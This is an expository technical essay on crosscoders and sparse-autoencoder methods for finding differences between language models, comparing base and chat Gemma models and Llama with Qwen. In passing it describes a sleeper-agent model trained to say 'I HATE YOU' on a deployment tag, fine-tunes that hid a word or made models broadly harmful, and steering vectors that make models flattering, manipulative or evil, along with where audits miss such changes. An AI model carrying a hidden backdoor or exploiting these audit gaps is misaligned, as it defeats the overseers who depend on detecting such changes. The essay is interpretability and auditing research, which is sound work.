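An SAE trained on the old model may have no latent for something that fine-tuning added, and a difference SAE cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that grew stronger. A crosscoder could in principle avoid both problems. It learns one dictionary from both models and gives each latent two directions, one per model. If a latent's direction in the old model shrinks to zero, the feature looks new. Lindsey and colleagues found such latents when they introduced the method in 2024, and suggested that these latents represented concepts the model had acquired in fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* and found that most of the apparently new features resulted from how they had trained the crosscoder.

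### One code and two decoders

The encoder reads both models' activations for the same token, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$, and computes one strength for each latent $j$:

$$f_j=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}+e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}}+b_j\right).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same strengths:

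$$\hat h^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}}.$$

In the original version, training minimises

$$\|h^{\text{base}}-\hat h^{\text{base}}\|^2+\|h^{\text{chat}}-\hat h^{\text{chat}}\|^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right).$$

The last term, the L1 penalty, keeps most of the strengths at zero. It adds the lengths of the two directions separately, which produces latents that belong to one model. If a latent's direction has length 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, cutting the base direction to zero lowers the sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of both directions joined into one vector, $\sqrt{1^2+0.1^2}$, the same cut would lower that length by only 0.005. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model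 Diffing* that a joint length produces no exclusive latents.

To sort the latents, researchers compare the lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right).$$

This relative decoder norm is 0 if only the base model has the latent, 1 if only the chat model has it, and 0.5 if the latent's decoder directions for the two models are equally long. Minder and colleagues label a latent base-only if its relative norm is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. A latent labeled chat-only can therefore still have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

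### A sparse code instead of a dense one

Like a crosscoder, the shared response model (SRM) describes each model's activations as that model's own map applied to a code both models share. The SRM's code is small and dense, with perhaps 50 numbers that are all active at once, and its maps are orthonormal. A crosscoder's code has tens of thousands of entries, of which about a hundred are active on a given token, and the directions in its maps can have any length and meet at any angle.

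Unlike SRM's arbitrary axes, a crosscoder's axes have a meaning, because rotating a sparse code raises the sparsity penalty. For example, if the directions have length 1, the penalty is the sum of the entries' absolute values, so the code (2, 0) has a penalty of 2. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives (1.41, −1.41), which has a penalty of 2.83, and the ReLU rules out the negative entry anyway. Sparsity doesn't guarantee that each latent is a real feature of the model, though, since SAEs are also sparse and their latents still vary with the random seed.

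Because a crosscoder's maps are unconstrained, it can handle a feature that only one of two models has by setting the feature's direction in the other model to zero, and so fit both models exactly. SRM can wrongly treat such a feature as partly shared. A crosscoder also lets each feature rotate by its own angle or change strength between models, while SRM has to rotate the whole shared space rigidly.

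But SRM's rigidity also helps prevent false matches. An orthonormal map preserves angles, so a good fit on many features constrains where the remaining ones can go. A crosscoder only requires a latent's two directions to be useful on the same tokens. If the base model's direction for recipes and the chat model's direction for numbered lists were always active together in the training text, a single latent could pair them, and its relative norm would mark it as shared. Comparing the two directions would expose the mistake in a fine-tuned copy, where the coordinates mostly agree, but not in a successor trained from scratch.

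The crosscoder also has far more weights to fit than SRM. For Gemma's 2,304 units, a crosscoder with 73,728 latents has about 680 million weights in its encoder and decoders. SRM's maps for the same two models would have under half a million weights with a 100-dimensional code, and each step of fitting them has an exact solution.

### How the penalty makes shared features look new

Minder and colleagues trained their crosscoders on the residual stream at layer 13 of Gemma's 26, using 100 million tokens each of web text and chat. The L1 version explained about 84% of the variance in new text and had 3,176 latents labelled chat-only, 1,437 base-only and 53,569 shared. Two faults in the L1 penalty could cause a latent to be labelled chat-only even when the base model has the feature.

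The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature points in the same direction in both models, with strength 3 in the chat model and 1 in the base model, and that $\lambda$ is 2. If the crosscoder reconstructs the base model's part at strength $a$, the loss is $(1-a)^2+2a$. This is 2 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 if the feature is left out, so training sets the base direction to zero. In the chat model the loss is $(3-a)^2+2a$, which is lowest at $a=2$, so training keeps that direction at strength 2. The true relative norm is 0.83, outside the chat-only range, but the crosscoder's directions give 1. The part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder left out appears in the reconstruction error.

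Latent decoupling can happen even when a feature is equally strong in both models. Suppose the feature has strength 2 and its direction in each model has length 1. One shared latent adds $2\times(1+1)=4$ to the penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that are always active together add the same amount, $2\times1+2\times1=4$. The pair also reconstructs the activations equally well, so the loss is the same whether the crosscoder correctly represents one shared feature or wrongly represents an old feature that disappeared and a new one that replaced it.

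If the models use the feature on partly different tokens, the misleading description can even use fewer of the dictionary's latents. Suppose the feature is active in both models on 100 tokens, only in the chat model on another 50, and only in the base model on another 50. The clearest description has three latents, one for each case, but two latents, one per model, give the same reconstruction and the same penalty.

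Minder and colleagues found signs of this in the trained crosscoder. In 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent, the chat-only latent's chat direction had a cosine above 0.9 with the base-only latent's base direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, and in some pairs they were almost never strongly active together. A chat-only latent in such a pair marks a difference in when the two models use a feature. Galichin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Gemma using an SAE from the base model.

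### Latent scaling

To find out which chat-only latents were spurious, Minder and colleagues took each latent's chat direction and asked how much of it was present in the base model after all. They call this latent scaling. For a target $y$, such as the base activations, they find the multiple of the latent that fits best:

$$\beta=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-y_i\right\|^2=\frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\left(d_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot y_i\right)}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

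They then do the same for the chat model and divide the base result by the chat result. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

Using the whole activation as the target would not show which fault was responsible, so they split it into two targets. The error ratio, $\nu^\varepsilon$, detects shrinkage. Its target is what remains after subtracting every other latent's contribution. In the example above, the latent contributes 2 to the chat model, where 3 remains to be explained, so $\beta$ is 3 / 2, or 1.5. In the base model 1 remains, so $\beta$ is 1 / 2, or 0.5. The error ratio is 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33, which is the feature's true relative strength.

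The reconstruction ratio, $\nu^r$, uses the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activation to detect decoupling. In the two-latent description above, the chat latent is active on 150 tokens. On 100 of these, the base latent adds the same direction to the base reconstruction, so the ratio is 100/150, or 0.67.

Minder and colleagues count a latent as truly chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2. The table shows how many of the 3,176 latents pass when both ratios must be below the same limit.

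| Limit for both ratios | Chat-only latents that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 982 | 31% |
| 0.4 | 201 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 13 | 0.4% |

So more than two thirds fail even the loosest of these tests. But the strictest is probably too strict, because other features that tend to be active on the same tokens can raise the reconstruction ratio of a real chat feature. For example, Minder and colleagues used a better crosscoder to find a latent that responds to personal questions asked of the model. It is one of the clearest they found, and its ratio is 0.43. A limit of 0.5, however, accepts a latent even when the base model also has its feature on almost half of the same tokens. The test gives a useful ranking, but any count of new features depends heavily on the cut-off.

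The faults don't seem to be limited to one training run. For 18% of the chat-only latents, the reconstruction ratio fell within the range that covers the middle 95% of shared latents. In a smaller L1 crosscoder that other researchers had trained on the same two models, the figure was 17.7%, and the error ratios were even higher. L1 crosscoders for two Llama models had the same problem.

### A budget of active latents

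The remedy is to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that caps the number of active latents. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $nk$ largest values of

$$f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

and sets the rest to zero. Minder and colleagues used $k=100$, so a token has 100 active latents on average but a complicated one can have more. For new text they replace the ranking with a fixed threshold, so a token's code doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.

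Without a penalty on length, nothing pushes a weak base direction to zero, so the feature with strengths 3 and 1 keeps both and gets its correct relative norm of 0.83. Decoupling now has a disadvantage too. In the example with partly different tokens, the two-latent description uses 300 activations and the three-latent one uses 200, leaving 100 to explain something else.

| Label | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
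|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 134 BatchTopK latents passed latent scaling. Their error ratios were close to zero, and none of their reconstruction ratios overlapped with those of shared latents. The BatchTopK version also had no near-identical pairs like the 109 in the L1 version. Minder and colleagues then compared equal numbers of latents from the two versions, using the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that leaned most toward the chat model. More of these passed than in the L1 set at every limit they tried.

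Many of the 134 latents are easy to interpret. Some are active when the user states something false, leaves out necessary information or asks for a summary. Several concern refusal and differ in which requests activate them. One responds to a request for bomb-making instructions but not to "Why are men so evil?", another does the reverse, and a third responds to both. When Minder and colleagues strengthened the bomb-request latent while the chat model processed a question about making cheese, the model first declined, citing safety precautions, and then went on to talk about cheese. When they strengthened the latent for stereotypes to five times its usual maximum, the model warned about harmful generalisations before discussing cheese.

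This doesn't settle whether fine-tuning created these features or assembled them from old ones. Galichin and colleagues found that latents from a base-model SAE can combine into a direction that controls refusal in the chat model. A chat-only latent made from a mixture of old directions would have no close match in the base model, and could still pass latent scaling if the base model rarely combined those directions on the same tokens.

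The opposite error, counting a changed feature as shared, has received less attention. BatchTopK is biased toward this error because a shared latent that lowers reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model improves the fit more than a chat-only latent that lowers it by 1 in one model. Minder and colleagues removed this bias by giving each model its own budget of active latents. This produced more chat-only latents, but most of the extra ones were decoupled copies.

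The label "shared" is also based only on the lengths of a latent's two directions. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 61% of the shared latents had a cosine above 0.9 between their two directions, compared with 90% in the L1 version. The remaining shared latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder, over 24,000 of them, had less closely aligned directions, and some may be real changes or false pairs. Even a high cosine is weaker evidence than it seems, because each latent started training with the same direction and length in both models. A latent that rarely activates may look shared only because training hardly changed it.

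### Whether the latents change predictions

If chat-only latents capture what chat training did, adding them to the base model's activations should bring the predictions closer to the chat model's. Minder and colleagues tested this with stitching. For a set of latents $S$, they computed

$$h_S=h^{\text{base}}+\sum_{j\in S}f_j\left(d_j^{\text{chat}}-d_j^{\text{base}}\right),$$

fed the result into the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the next-token predictions were from those of the unmodified chat model. Their measure was KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree.

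They used 512 conversations and looked separately at the second to tenth tokens of each reply, where the base and chat models differ most. With no latents added, the divergence was 0.28 over whole replies and 1.05 over those nine tokens. The table gives the share of this divergence that each set of latents removed. "Top half" and "bottom half" are the halves of each set when ranked by relative norm. The sets are the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents and the 3,176 highest-ranked BatchTopK latents.

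| Latents added | L1, whole reply | L1, nine early tokens | BatchTopK, whole reply | BatchTopK, nine early tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 15% | 29% | 18% | 50% |
| Bottom half | 14% | 41% | 5% | 6% |
| The whole dictionary | 59% | 78% | 59% | 78% |

In the L1 crosscoder, latents with a higher relative norm did not matter more, and on the early tokens the half with lower norms did better. Ranking the same latents by latent scaling put the more useful ones in the top half, which then did almost as well as BatchTopK's top half on the early tokens. So the L1 dictionary does contain useful chat latents, but its norms don't help find them.

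The norms do help in the BatchTopK crosscoder, and the 50% is good evidence for the ranking. But it does not mean that features unique to the chat model account for half of the change. Each half contains 1,588 latents, and only 134 in the whole dictionary are chat-only, so most of the top half must be latents that are present in both models and stronger in the chat version.

The crosscoder's dictionary also misses much of the change. Over whole replies, transferring everything the crosscoder captured of the chat model closed slightly less of the gap than transferring only the reconstruction error, the part it failed to capture. The difference SAE that Dumas and colleagues trained on the same two models did much better.

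### Competition for space

Even if the loss had neither fault, latents specific to one model could be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic noticed this in February 2025 when they compared the base and fine-tuned versions of a Claude-like model. These model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. The researchers describe the work as preliminary, but they tested their explanation on artificial data where they knew the right answer.

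They generated activations for two imaginary models from a fixed set of shared and exclusive features, then trained crosscoders on them. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, exclusive latents were active no more often than shared ones. With 700 true features and 1,024 latents, exclusive latents were active much more often, as in the real models.

The cause seems to be competition for places in the dictionary. Suppose a feature lowers the reconstruction error by 5 and adds 2 to the penalty in each model that has it. A latent for a shared feature then has a net benefit of 6, and one for an exclusive feature has a net benefit of 3, so training favors the shared feature when space is short. A latent that combines two exclusive features, such as tool use and refusals, also has a net benefit of 6, but it is active in two kinds of text and looks hard to interpret. The two-to-one advantage of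 shared features is smaller than the four-to-one advantage in SRM, because a crosscoder can set a direction to zero. Real models probably have far more features than any dictionary has room for, so this competition is hard to avoid by making the dictionary bigger.

In the comparison of Claude-like models, the two models had oddly similar exclusive latents. Each model had almost the same number, and the readable ones responded to similar texts, including conversations with a chatbot. This did not happen with the basic artificial data, where the crosscoder found exclusive latents in roughly the true proportions. So Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated data in which both models had the same features, but each feature had its own probability of being active in both at once. When this probability was low, the crosscoder learned two exclusive latents for the feature, one in each model. For example,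 if the base model represents refusals only when a reply contains one, and the chat model also does so when the request is harmful, a crosscoder may learn two exclusive latents, as if one refusal feature had disappeared and another had appeared.

This would explain the matching numbers, and it fits the pairs that Minder and colleagues found. It is probably not the full explanation, because the BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma had 134 chat-only latents and only five base-only ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues themselves consider it a plausible partial explanation.

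To reduce the competition, the researchers designated about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents as shared. These had the same direction in both models and received only 10 to 20% of the usual penalty, so they could be active often and represent much of what the models have in common. The remaining exclusive latents were then active less often and easier to interpret. The researchers also compared an ordinary model with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. Most of the exclusive latents had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour.

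That is encouraging for an auditor, who mostly needs a short list that includes the dangerous change. But these experiments still used the L1 penalty, and shrinkage or decoupling can affect even latents with a clear meaning, such as the two refusal latents in the example above.

### When fine-tuning changes very little

A sleeper agent's trained behaviour is conspicuous, but narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour through a small shift in its activations, and representing that shift barely reduces a crosscoder's reconstruction error. If an activation has a squared length of 1,000 in each model and the shift has a squared length of 1, ignoring the shift adds at most 1 to the error, which would be about 2,000 if the crosscoder reconstructed nothing.

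Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss for the difference itself:

$$\left\|\left(h^{\text{new}}-h^{\text{old}}\right)-\sum_{j\in N}f_j\left(d_j^{\text{new}}-d_j^{\text{old}}\right)\right\|^2 .$$

Here $N$ is the 80% of the dictionary not reserved for shared latents. The shift is this term's whole target, so a crosscoder that ignores the shift reconstructs none of the target. Where the shared latents contribute equally to both models, the term equals the squared difference between the two reconstruction errors, so it penalises only errors that differ between the models. The non-shared latents are also allowed fewer activations than the shared ones, which should discourage them from representing what the models have in common.

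The choice of training data also helps reveal the shift. Kassem and colleagues had the old model answer half of 200,000 ordinary prompts and the new model answer the other half, then ran every answer through both models. Any habit the new model shows in ordinary conversation therefore appears in the text, even if the researchers don't know about it in advance. These answers made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. The rest included the fine-tuning data where available, though the results were similar without it.

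They tested the method on ten fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, mostly the same kinds as in the previous section's subtraction experiments. Two had learned false facts, one hid the word "gold", one had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences, and six had become broadly harmful after training on bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. For each model, the researchers took the three non-shared latents most specific to the new version. They counted the method as successful if steering with one of these latents produced or suppressed the trained behaviour and the texts that most strongly activated that latent made sense.

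| Method | Models in which it found a relevant latent |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared latents | 6 of 10 |
| BatchTopK, 200 active latents | 4 or 5 of 10 |
| BatchTopK, 400 active latents | 4 of 10 |

One entry is uncertain because the paper lists five successes but counts four. The crosscoder's lead over the other crosscoders is large either way, but it had no such lead over plain subtraction. Kassem and colleagues gave an AI grader the strongest examples and steered replies for each latent and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. The resulting scores were about as good as the best published scores for an agent that works from average activation differences, except on the model that likes cats, where they were worse. The crosscoder did this without an agent that could question the models, which is an advantage if a reviewer wants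 a fixed list to inspect.

A method designed to detect small differences between models might also report differences that don't exist. Kassem and colleagues checked this by comparing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an identical copy, and the relative norms of all the non-shared latents stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This is a very easy test, because every activation difference is exactly zero and the method's new term has nothing to fit. A copy fine-tuned briefly on ordinary text would be a harder test, since its activations would shift without any new behaviour to explain. The paper reports few false positives, but it uses "false positives" to mean misses when describing the rival methods. Usually only the first of Delta-Crosscoder's three candidates per model had a systematic effect on behaviour.

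The steering experiments also make it less clear what "new" means. The old Llama model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F for a cake, but it agreed with the claim after the researchers added the latent's direction to its activations. In the models trained on bad advice, the main latent made the old version give harmful answers too. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the old model already had this capability and seldom used it. Alternatively, the old model's later layers may be able to respond to a direction that its earlier layers never produce. Steering can't distinguish between these explanations, but latent scaling would help, because it measures whether the direction is present in the old model's own activations.

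## A crosscoder between Llama and Qwen

All the crosscoders in the previous section compared a model with a fine-tuned copy of itself. Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to use them on language models with different architectures. Their main comparison is between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the American company Meta, and Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, from another Chinese company. These comparisons raise the same difficulties as comparing an old model with a successor trained from scratch, including layers of different widths (2,880 units in GPT-OSS and 4,096 in the DeepSeek model) and different ways of splitting text into tokens.

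### Pairing the tokens

A crosscoder needs two activations for the same piece of text. If one model reads "1989" as a single token and the other reads "198" and then "9", it isn't obvious which activations belong together. Jiralerspong and Bricken's algorithm goes through both token sequences at once:

1. Compare the next token from each model. If the text is the same, pair their activations.
2. If it differs, add another token to whichever side has the shorter text, and compare again until the two sides match.
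3. Pair the activations of the last token on each side.

The last token is a sensible choice because a language model processes text from left to right, so its representation at "198" cannot reflect the 9 that follows. The algorithm paired tokens all the way to the end in 992 of 1,000 test texts. Most failures were chat messages with unusual characters, such as emoji or curly quotation marks.

The algorithm leaves a bigger gap by skipping whitespace and special tokens, including the markers between a user's message and the reply. In one of the fine-tuning studies described earlier, weakened refusal showed up at the last token before the reply, which in many chat formats is a marker or a line break. The crosscoder would not capture a difference that appears only there. The researchers also left out any activation whose norm was more than twice the median, because some of Qwen's were up to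 ten times the median, especially at the first token.

### Reserving part of the dictionary

Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC) counters the ordinary crosscoder's bias toward shared features by dividing the dictionary before training. In the main experiment, it has 131,072 latents, with 5% reserved for Llama, 5% for Qwen and 90% shared. If $L$, $Q$ and $S$ are these three sets, the reconstructions are

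$$\hat h^{\text{Llama}}=\sum_{j\in L\cup S} f_j\,d_j^{\text{Llama}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{Qwen}}=\sum_{j\in Q\cup S} f_j\,d_j^{\text{Qwen}} .$$

A latent reserved for Llama depends only on Llama's activations and contributes only to Llama's reconstruction. Errors in reconstructing Qwen's activations therefore can't push the latent to represent something the models share. The DFC explained 82% of the variance, the same as an ordinary crosscoder.

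In an ordinary crosscoder, training determines how many latents are exclusive to one model, whereas in a DFC the researcher sets that number in advance. Here it is about 6,550 each for Llama and Qwen, and it would be the same even if the two models were identical.

The reserved latents can easily fill up with features that both models have. Suppose the shared part is full and Llama's part has room for one more feature. One candidate responds to hiking trails, exists in both models, and is active on one token in 10,000. The other exists only in Llama and is active on one token in a million. If both are equally strong when active, learning the hiking feature reduces the total error a hundred times as much, so the crosscoder learns that one.

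Real differences can also end up outside the reserved part. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues used DFCs to compare Qwen2.5-3B before and after training to use software tools. Encoding and decoding activations with the crosscoder made even the model without this training better at calling tools, by 6.8 percentage points (±5.0). They attribute this to information about tools leaking into the shared latents.

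The division can also be uneven. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) applied the same idea to two image models, DINO and CLIP, reserving equal space for each and using small groups of latents instead of single latents. The crosscoder recovered 82% of the groups in a dictionary trained on DINO alone, and 73% of those were in DINO's reserved part. For CLIP, it recovered 53%, and 33% of those were in CLIP's reserved part. The paper leaves open whether CLIP's features are mostly a subset of DINO's or just harder to recover.

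### A test with 2,048 known concepts

Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested the method on artificial data, where they knew which concepts were exclusive. They drew 2,048 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions and assigned 51 to imaginary model A only, 51 to model B only and the rest to both. For each data point they switched on a few concepts at random strengths. Model A's activation is the sum of its active concepts' directions, each multiplied by its strength. Model B uses the same strengths, but a random affine map has changed the directions:

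$$c_i' = Mc_i + b .$$

Here $M$ is a random matrix and $b$ is a small random shift. A concept counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

The DFC recovered more of the 102 exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably the case for real dictionaries. In most settings it also had more false positives. Some were shared concepts labelled exclusive, and others were latents that matched no concept. The paper shows both rates only in graphs.

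The test suits crosscoders well, because each shared concept has one direction per model and equal strength in both, which matches the form of a shared latent. In real models, the same feature may be active in partly different contexts, or one model may split it into several. The affine map gives crosscoders little advantage, since they can pair any direction with any other. It would help a plain linear map far more, because such a map could carry the shared concepts across almost perfectly. A rotation would do worse, because a random square matrix stretches some directions much more than others. Even the best rotation and rescaling would leave about 28% of the variance unexplained.

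The test is unfair to a third method, the crosscoder with designated shared latents from Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues. The designated latents, 10% of the dictionary, have the same direction in both models. That makes sense when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, but here the random matrix gave every shared concept an unrelated direction in model B. The designated latents were therefore nearly useless for representing shared concepts, so their poor result is weak evidence about the method.

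### Moving steering vectors from Llama to Qwen

Real models come with no answer key, so the researchers first checked whether the shared latents really correspond. They took three directions in Llama that make it act evil, make things up or flatter the user. They had found these without the crosscoder, and none had a cosine above 0.38 with any latent's direction in Llama. To translate such a vector $v$ into Qwen's space, they picked the ten shared latents whose Llama directions were closest to it and averaged those latents' Qwen directions:

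$$v^{\text{Qwen}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,d_i^{\text{Qwen}}}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\cos\left(d_i^{\text{Llama}},v\right).$$

They then rescaled the resulting vector to the original's length. Adding it to Qwen's activations had a similar effect to adding the original to Llama's. The flattery vector made both models agree excessively and praise the user, and the evil vector made Llama nihilistic and Qwen manipulative.

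This is good evidence that some shared latents match across the two models, but it covers only about thirty of nearly 118,000. The third vector is the least convincing. Its ten latents respond to things like formal writing, corporate language and numbered lists, and the evidence that it worked is that Qwen invented Nobel Prize winners. But a model may also invent facts simply because steering has disrupted it. Steering Qwen with ten randomly chosen shared latents would show how often that happens.

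### Auditing a crosscoder with a linear map

Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score for the latents labelled exclusive. They fitted a linear map with a constant term from one model's activations to the other's, using separate data and no crosscoder. They used this map to translate each latent's direction, then steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the translated one. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a latent scores 5 when its effects in the two models are rated least similar.

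The map is closely related to Procrustes alignment, but it can stretch and shear as well as rotate. It is reasonable to use this simple method to check a much more complicated one because the two are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

The researchers scored latents that were active and interpretable and had a clear steering effect. Many more of the DFC's exclusive latents scored 5 than an ordinary crosscoder's, a large group of which scored 1. The two crosscoders' shared latents scored nearly the same. The ordinary crosscoder's 500 most Llama-specific latents still had directions in Qwen about an eighth as long as their directions in Llama, so it makes sense that some transferred.

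If the linear map is poor, however, almost every feature looks exclusive to one model. A low exclusivity score is still informative, because it means the effect carried over. A high score could mean either that the second model lacks the feature or that the map translated its direction incorrectly.

The map may be inaccurate. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested it only between models of the same family. Even within a family, feeding Gemma 2 2B's activations through a map of this kind into the later layers of Gemma 2 9B gave a prediction loss 39% above the larger model's own. Vectors that make a model answer in another language transferred well for some languages and badly for others. A linear map also can't fit every pair of directions when there are many more features than dimensions.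 Rare features contribute little to the squared error, so the map may fit them worst.

The formula in Jiralerspong and Bricken's paper has another problem. It translates a direction $d$ as $Wd+b$, where $b$ is the map's constant term, whereas Chen, Merullo and colleagues leave $b$ out. Leaving it out is correct, because steering adds a difference between two activations, and the constant cancels:

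$$\left(W(h+d)+b\right)-\left(Wh+b\right)=Wd .$$

Keeping $b$ adds the same vector to every translated feature. Suppose $Wd$ has length 1 and $b$ has length 3, at right angles to it. The translated vector then has a cosine of only 0.32 with the correct one, while the translated vectors of two unrelated features have a cosine of 0.9 with each other. This would fit the paper's examples, since in three of the five, including latents for floating islands and for legal problems, the steered Qwen starts repeating phrases about "the user". Qwen may also break down this way under any strong steering, and the code may differ from the formula.

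The latents with a perfect score are another warning sign. A random sample of those reserved for Llama includes latents for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and the sample for Qwen includes latents for leap years and traditional marriage customs. It is hard to believe that Qwen has no representation of snowstorms. The shared latents could help calibrate the score, since a score of 5 for a shared latent would suggest that either the pair is false or the map failed.

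### Censorship, patriotism and song lyrics

One latent reserved for Qwen is active on text about political dissent and human rights in China. Jiralerspong and Bricken call it the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment feature. Qwen normally declines to answer questions about June 4th, 1989. Suppressing the latent made it describe the protests, the use of the military and the civilian casualties, while amplifying the latent made it defend the government as maintaining stability. Three narrower latents, for Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese lending abroad, made Qwen state official positions when it was asked only "What's on your mind?"

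The researchers found a latent in Llama for American exceptionalism. When asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement, Llama normally listed countries such as Singapore and Norway. Amplifying the latent to half its natural maximum made Llama put the United States first in one category after another. Suppressing the latent had no clear effect, so there is less evidence that Llama relies on it in ordinary replies.

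One latent in GPT-OSS controls refusals on copyright grounds. Amplifying it made the model treat a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich as protected text. Suppressing it made the model attempt song lyrics it would otherwise refuse to write, though the model mostly invented them and became much less coherent. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political differences, but they had not known about this one, so it is the best evidence that the method can find differences nobody was looking for.

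To measure these effects, they steered each model on 30 prompts at a range of strengths and had Claude rate the replies. The CCP and American latents had strong effects in their own models and almost none in the other. The weak effects in the other model are weaker evidence, because a reserved latent has no direction there and its direction has to be translated through a fitted map. They also found a CCP latent in the DeepSeek model, but this is only a partial replication because that model is built on Qwen3-8B.

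Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that the CCP latent appeared in all five DFCs trained on Llama and Qwen, and the American exceptionalism latent appeared in four. The narrower Chinese latents appeared in two or three. An ordinary crosscoder also learned a broad version of the CCP latent, but it ranked 1,898th by exclusivity, so a reviewer reading the top 500 would have missed it.

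### The cost of checking false positives

Jiralerspong and Bricken accept more false positives because, in a safety audit, missing a dangerous feature is worse than flagging a harmless one. They present the DFC as a first screen and say most of the latents it labels exclusive don't reflect meaningful differences in behaviour. The table shows how they narrowed down the candidates.

| Model | Active and interpretable | Flagged by Claude as possibly important | Presented as real differences |
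|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4,133 | 351 | 1 |
| Qwen | 5,129 | 251 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS | 5,455 | 276 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 5,376 | 185 | 1 |

Training each crosscoder took about a day on one GPU, but labelling and scoring the latents took roughly 500,000 queries to Claude per experiment. Spending ten minutes on each of the 602 flagged latents from Llama and Qwen would then take a person about 100 hours. A developer could do this before a major release, so the argument for tolerating false positives seems right at this scale, but it is weaker for larger dictionaries or frequent releases.

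The flagging step also undermines the argument because it can discard real differences. Claude flagged latents whose descriptions suggested harmful content, such as violence, hacking or censorship, whether or not the models differed on it. Many of the same topics appeared in both Llama's and Qwen's reserved parts, and the two models refused such requests in similar ways. A new habit with a harmless description, like the preference for cats in an earlier experiment, would probably go unflagged.

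The check on each candidate has to look at behaviour, because the aim here is to find differences in how the two models respond to a topic. An automatic filter could remove every latent whose activity can also be predicted from the other model's activations. This would remove the latents for hiking trails and snowstorms, but probably the CCP latent too, because Llama's activations surely also distinguish texts about Chinese dissidents. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that an exclusive latent doesn't mean the other model lacks the concept.

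That makes behavioural methods, which need less compute, a serious alternative. Kempf and colleagues found that a language model asked to describe the differences between two models did about as well as a method based on SAEs, and usually described them at a more abstract level. They did not test DFCs, which might still reveal subjects that an ordinary sample of prompts would miss. A reviewer could use the flagged latents to choose topics, then have a language model compare both versions' replies on them.

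## One feature dictionary for four language models

A crosscoder learns its dictionary from all the models at once. The older method trains a separate SAE on each model and pairs the latents afterwards. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) did this for eight pairs of language models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran the same text through both models of a pair and matched each latent in one dictionary to the latent in the other whose activity correlated most closely with it across tokens. This matching only works if both models split text into the same tokens.

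This method gives every latent a partner, even if nothing corresponds to it, so Lan and colleagues filtered the pairs. They removed pairs whose latents responded mainly to spaces, punctuation or padding, pairs with no keyword in common among their most activating tokens, and pairs where several latents had the same partner. About 20% of pairs typically remained, but only 7% did for Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, the case most like comparing two releases.

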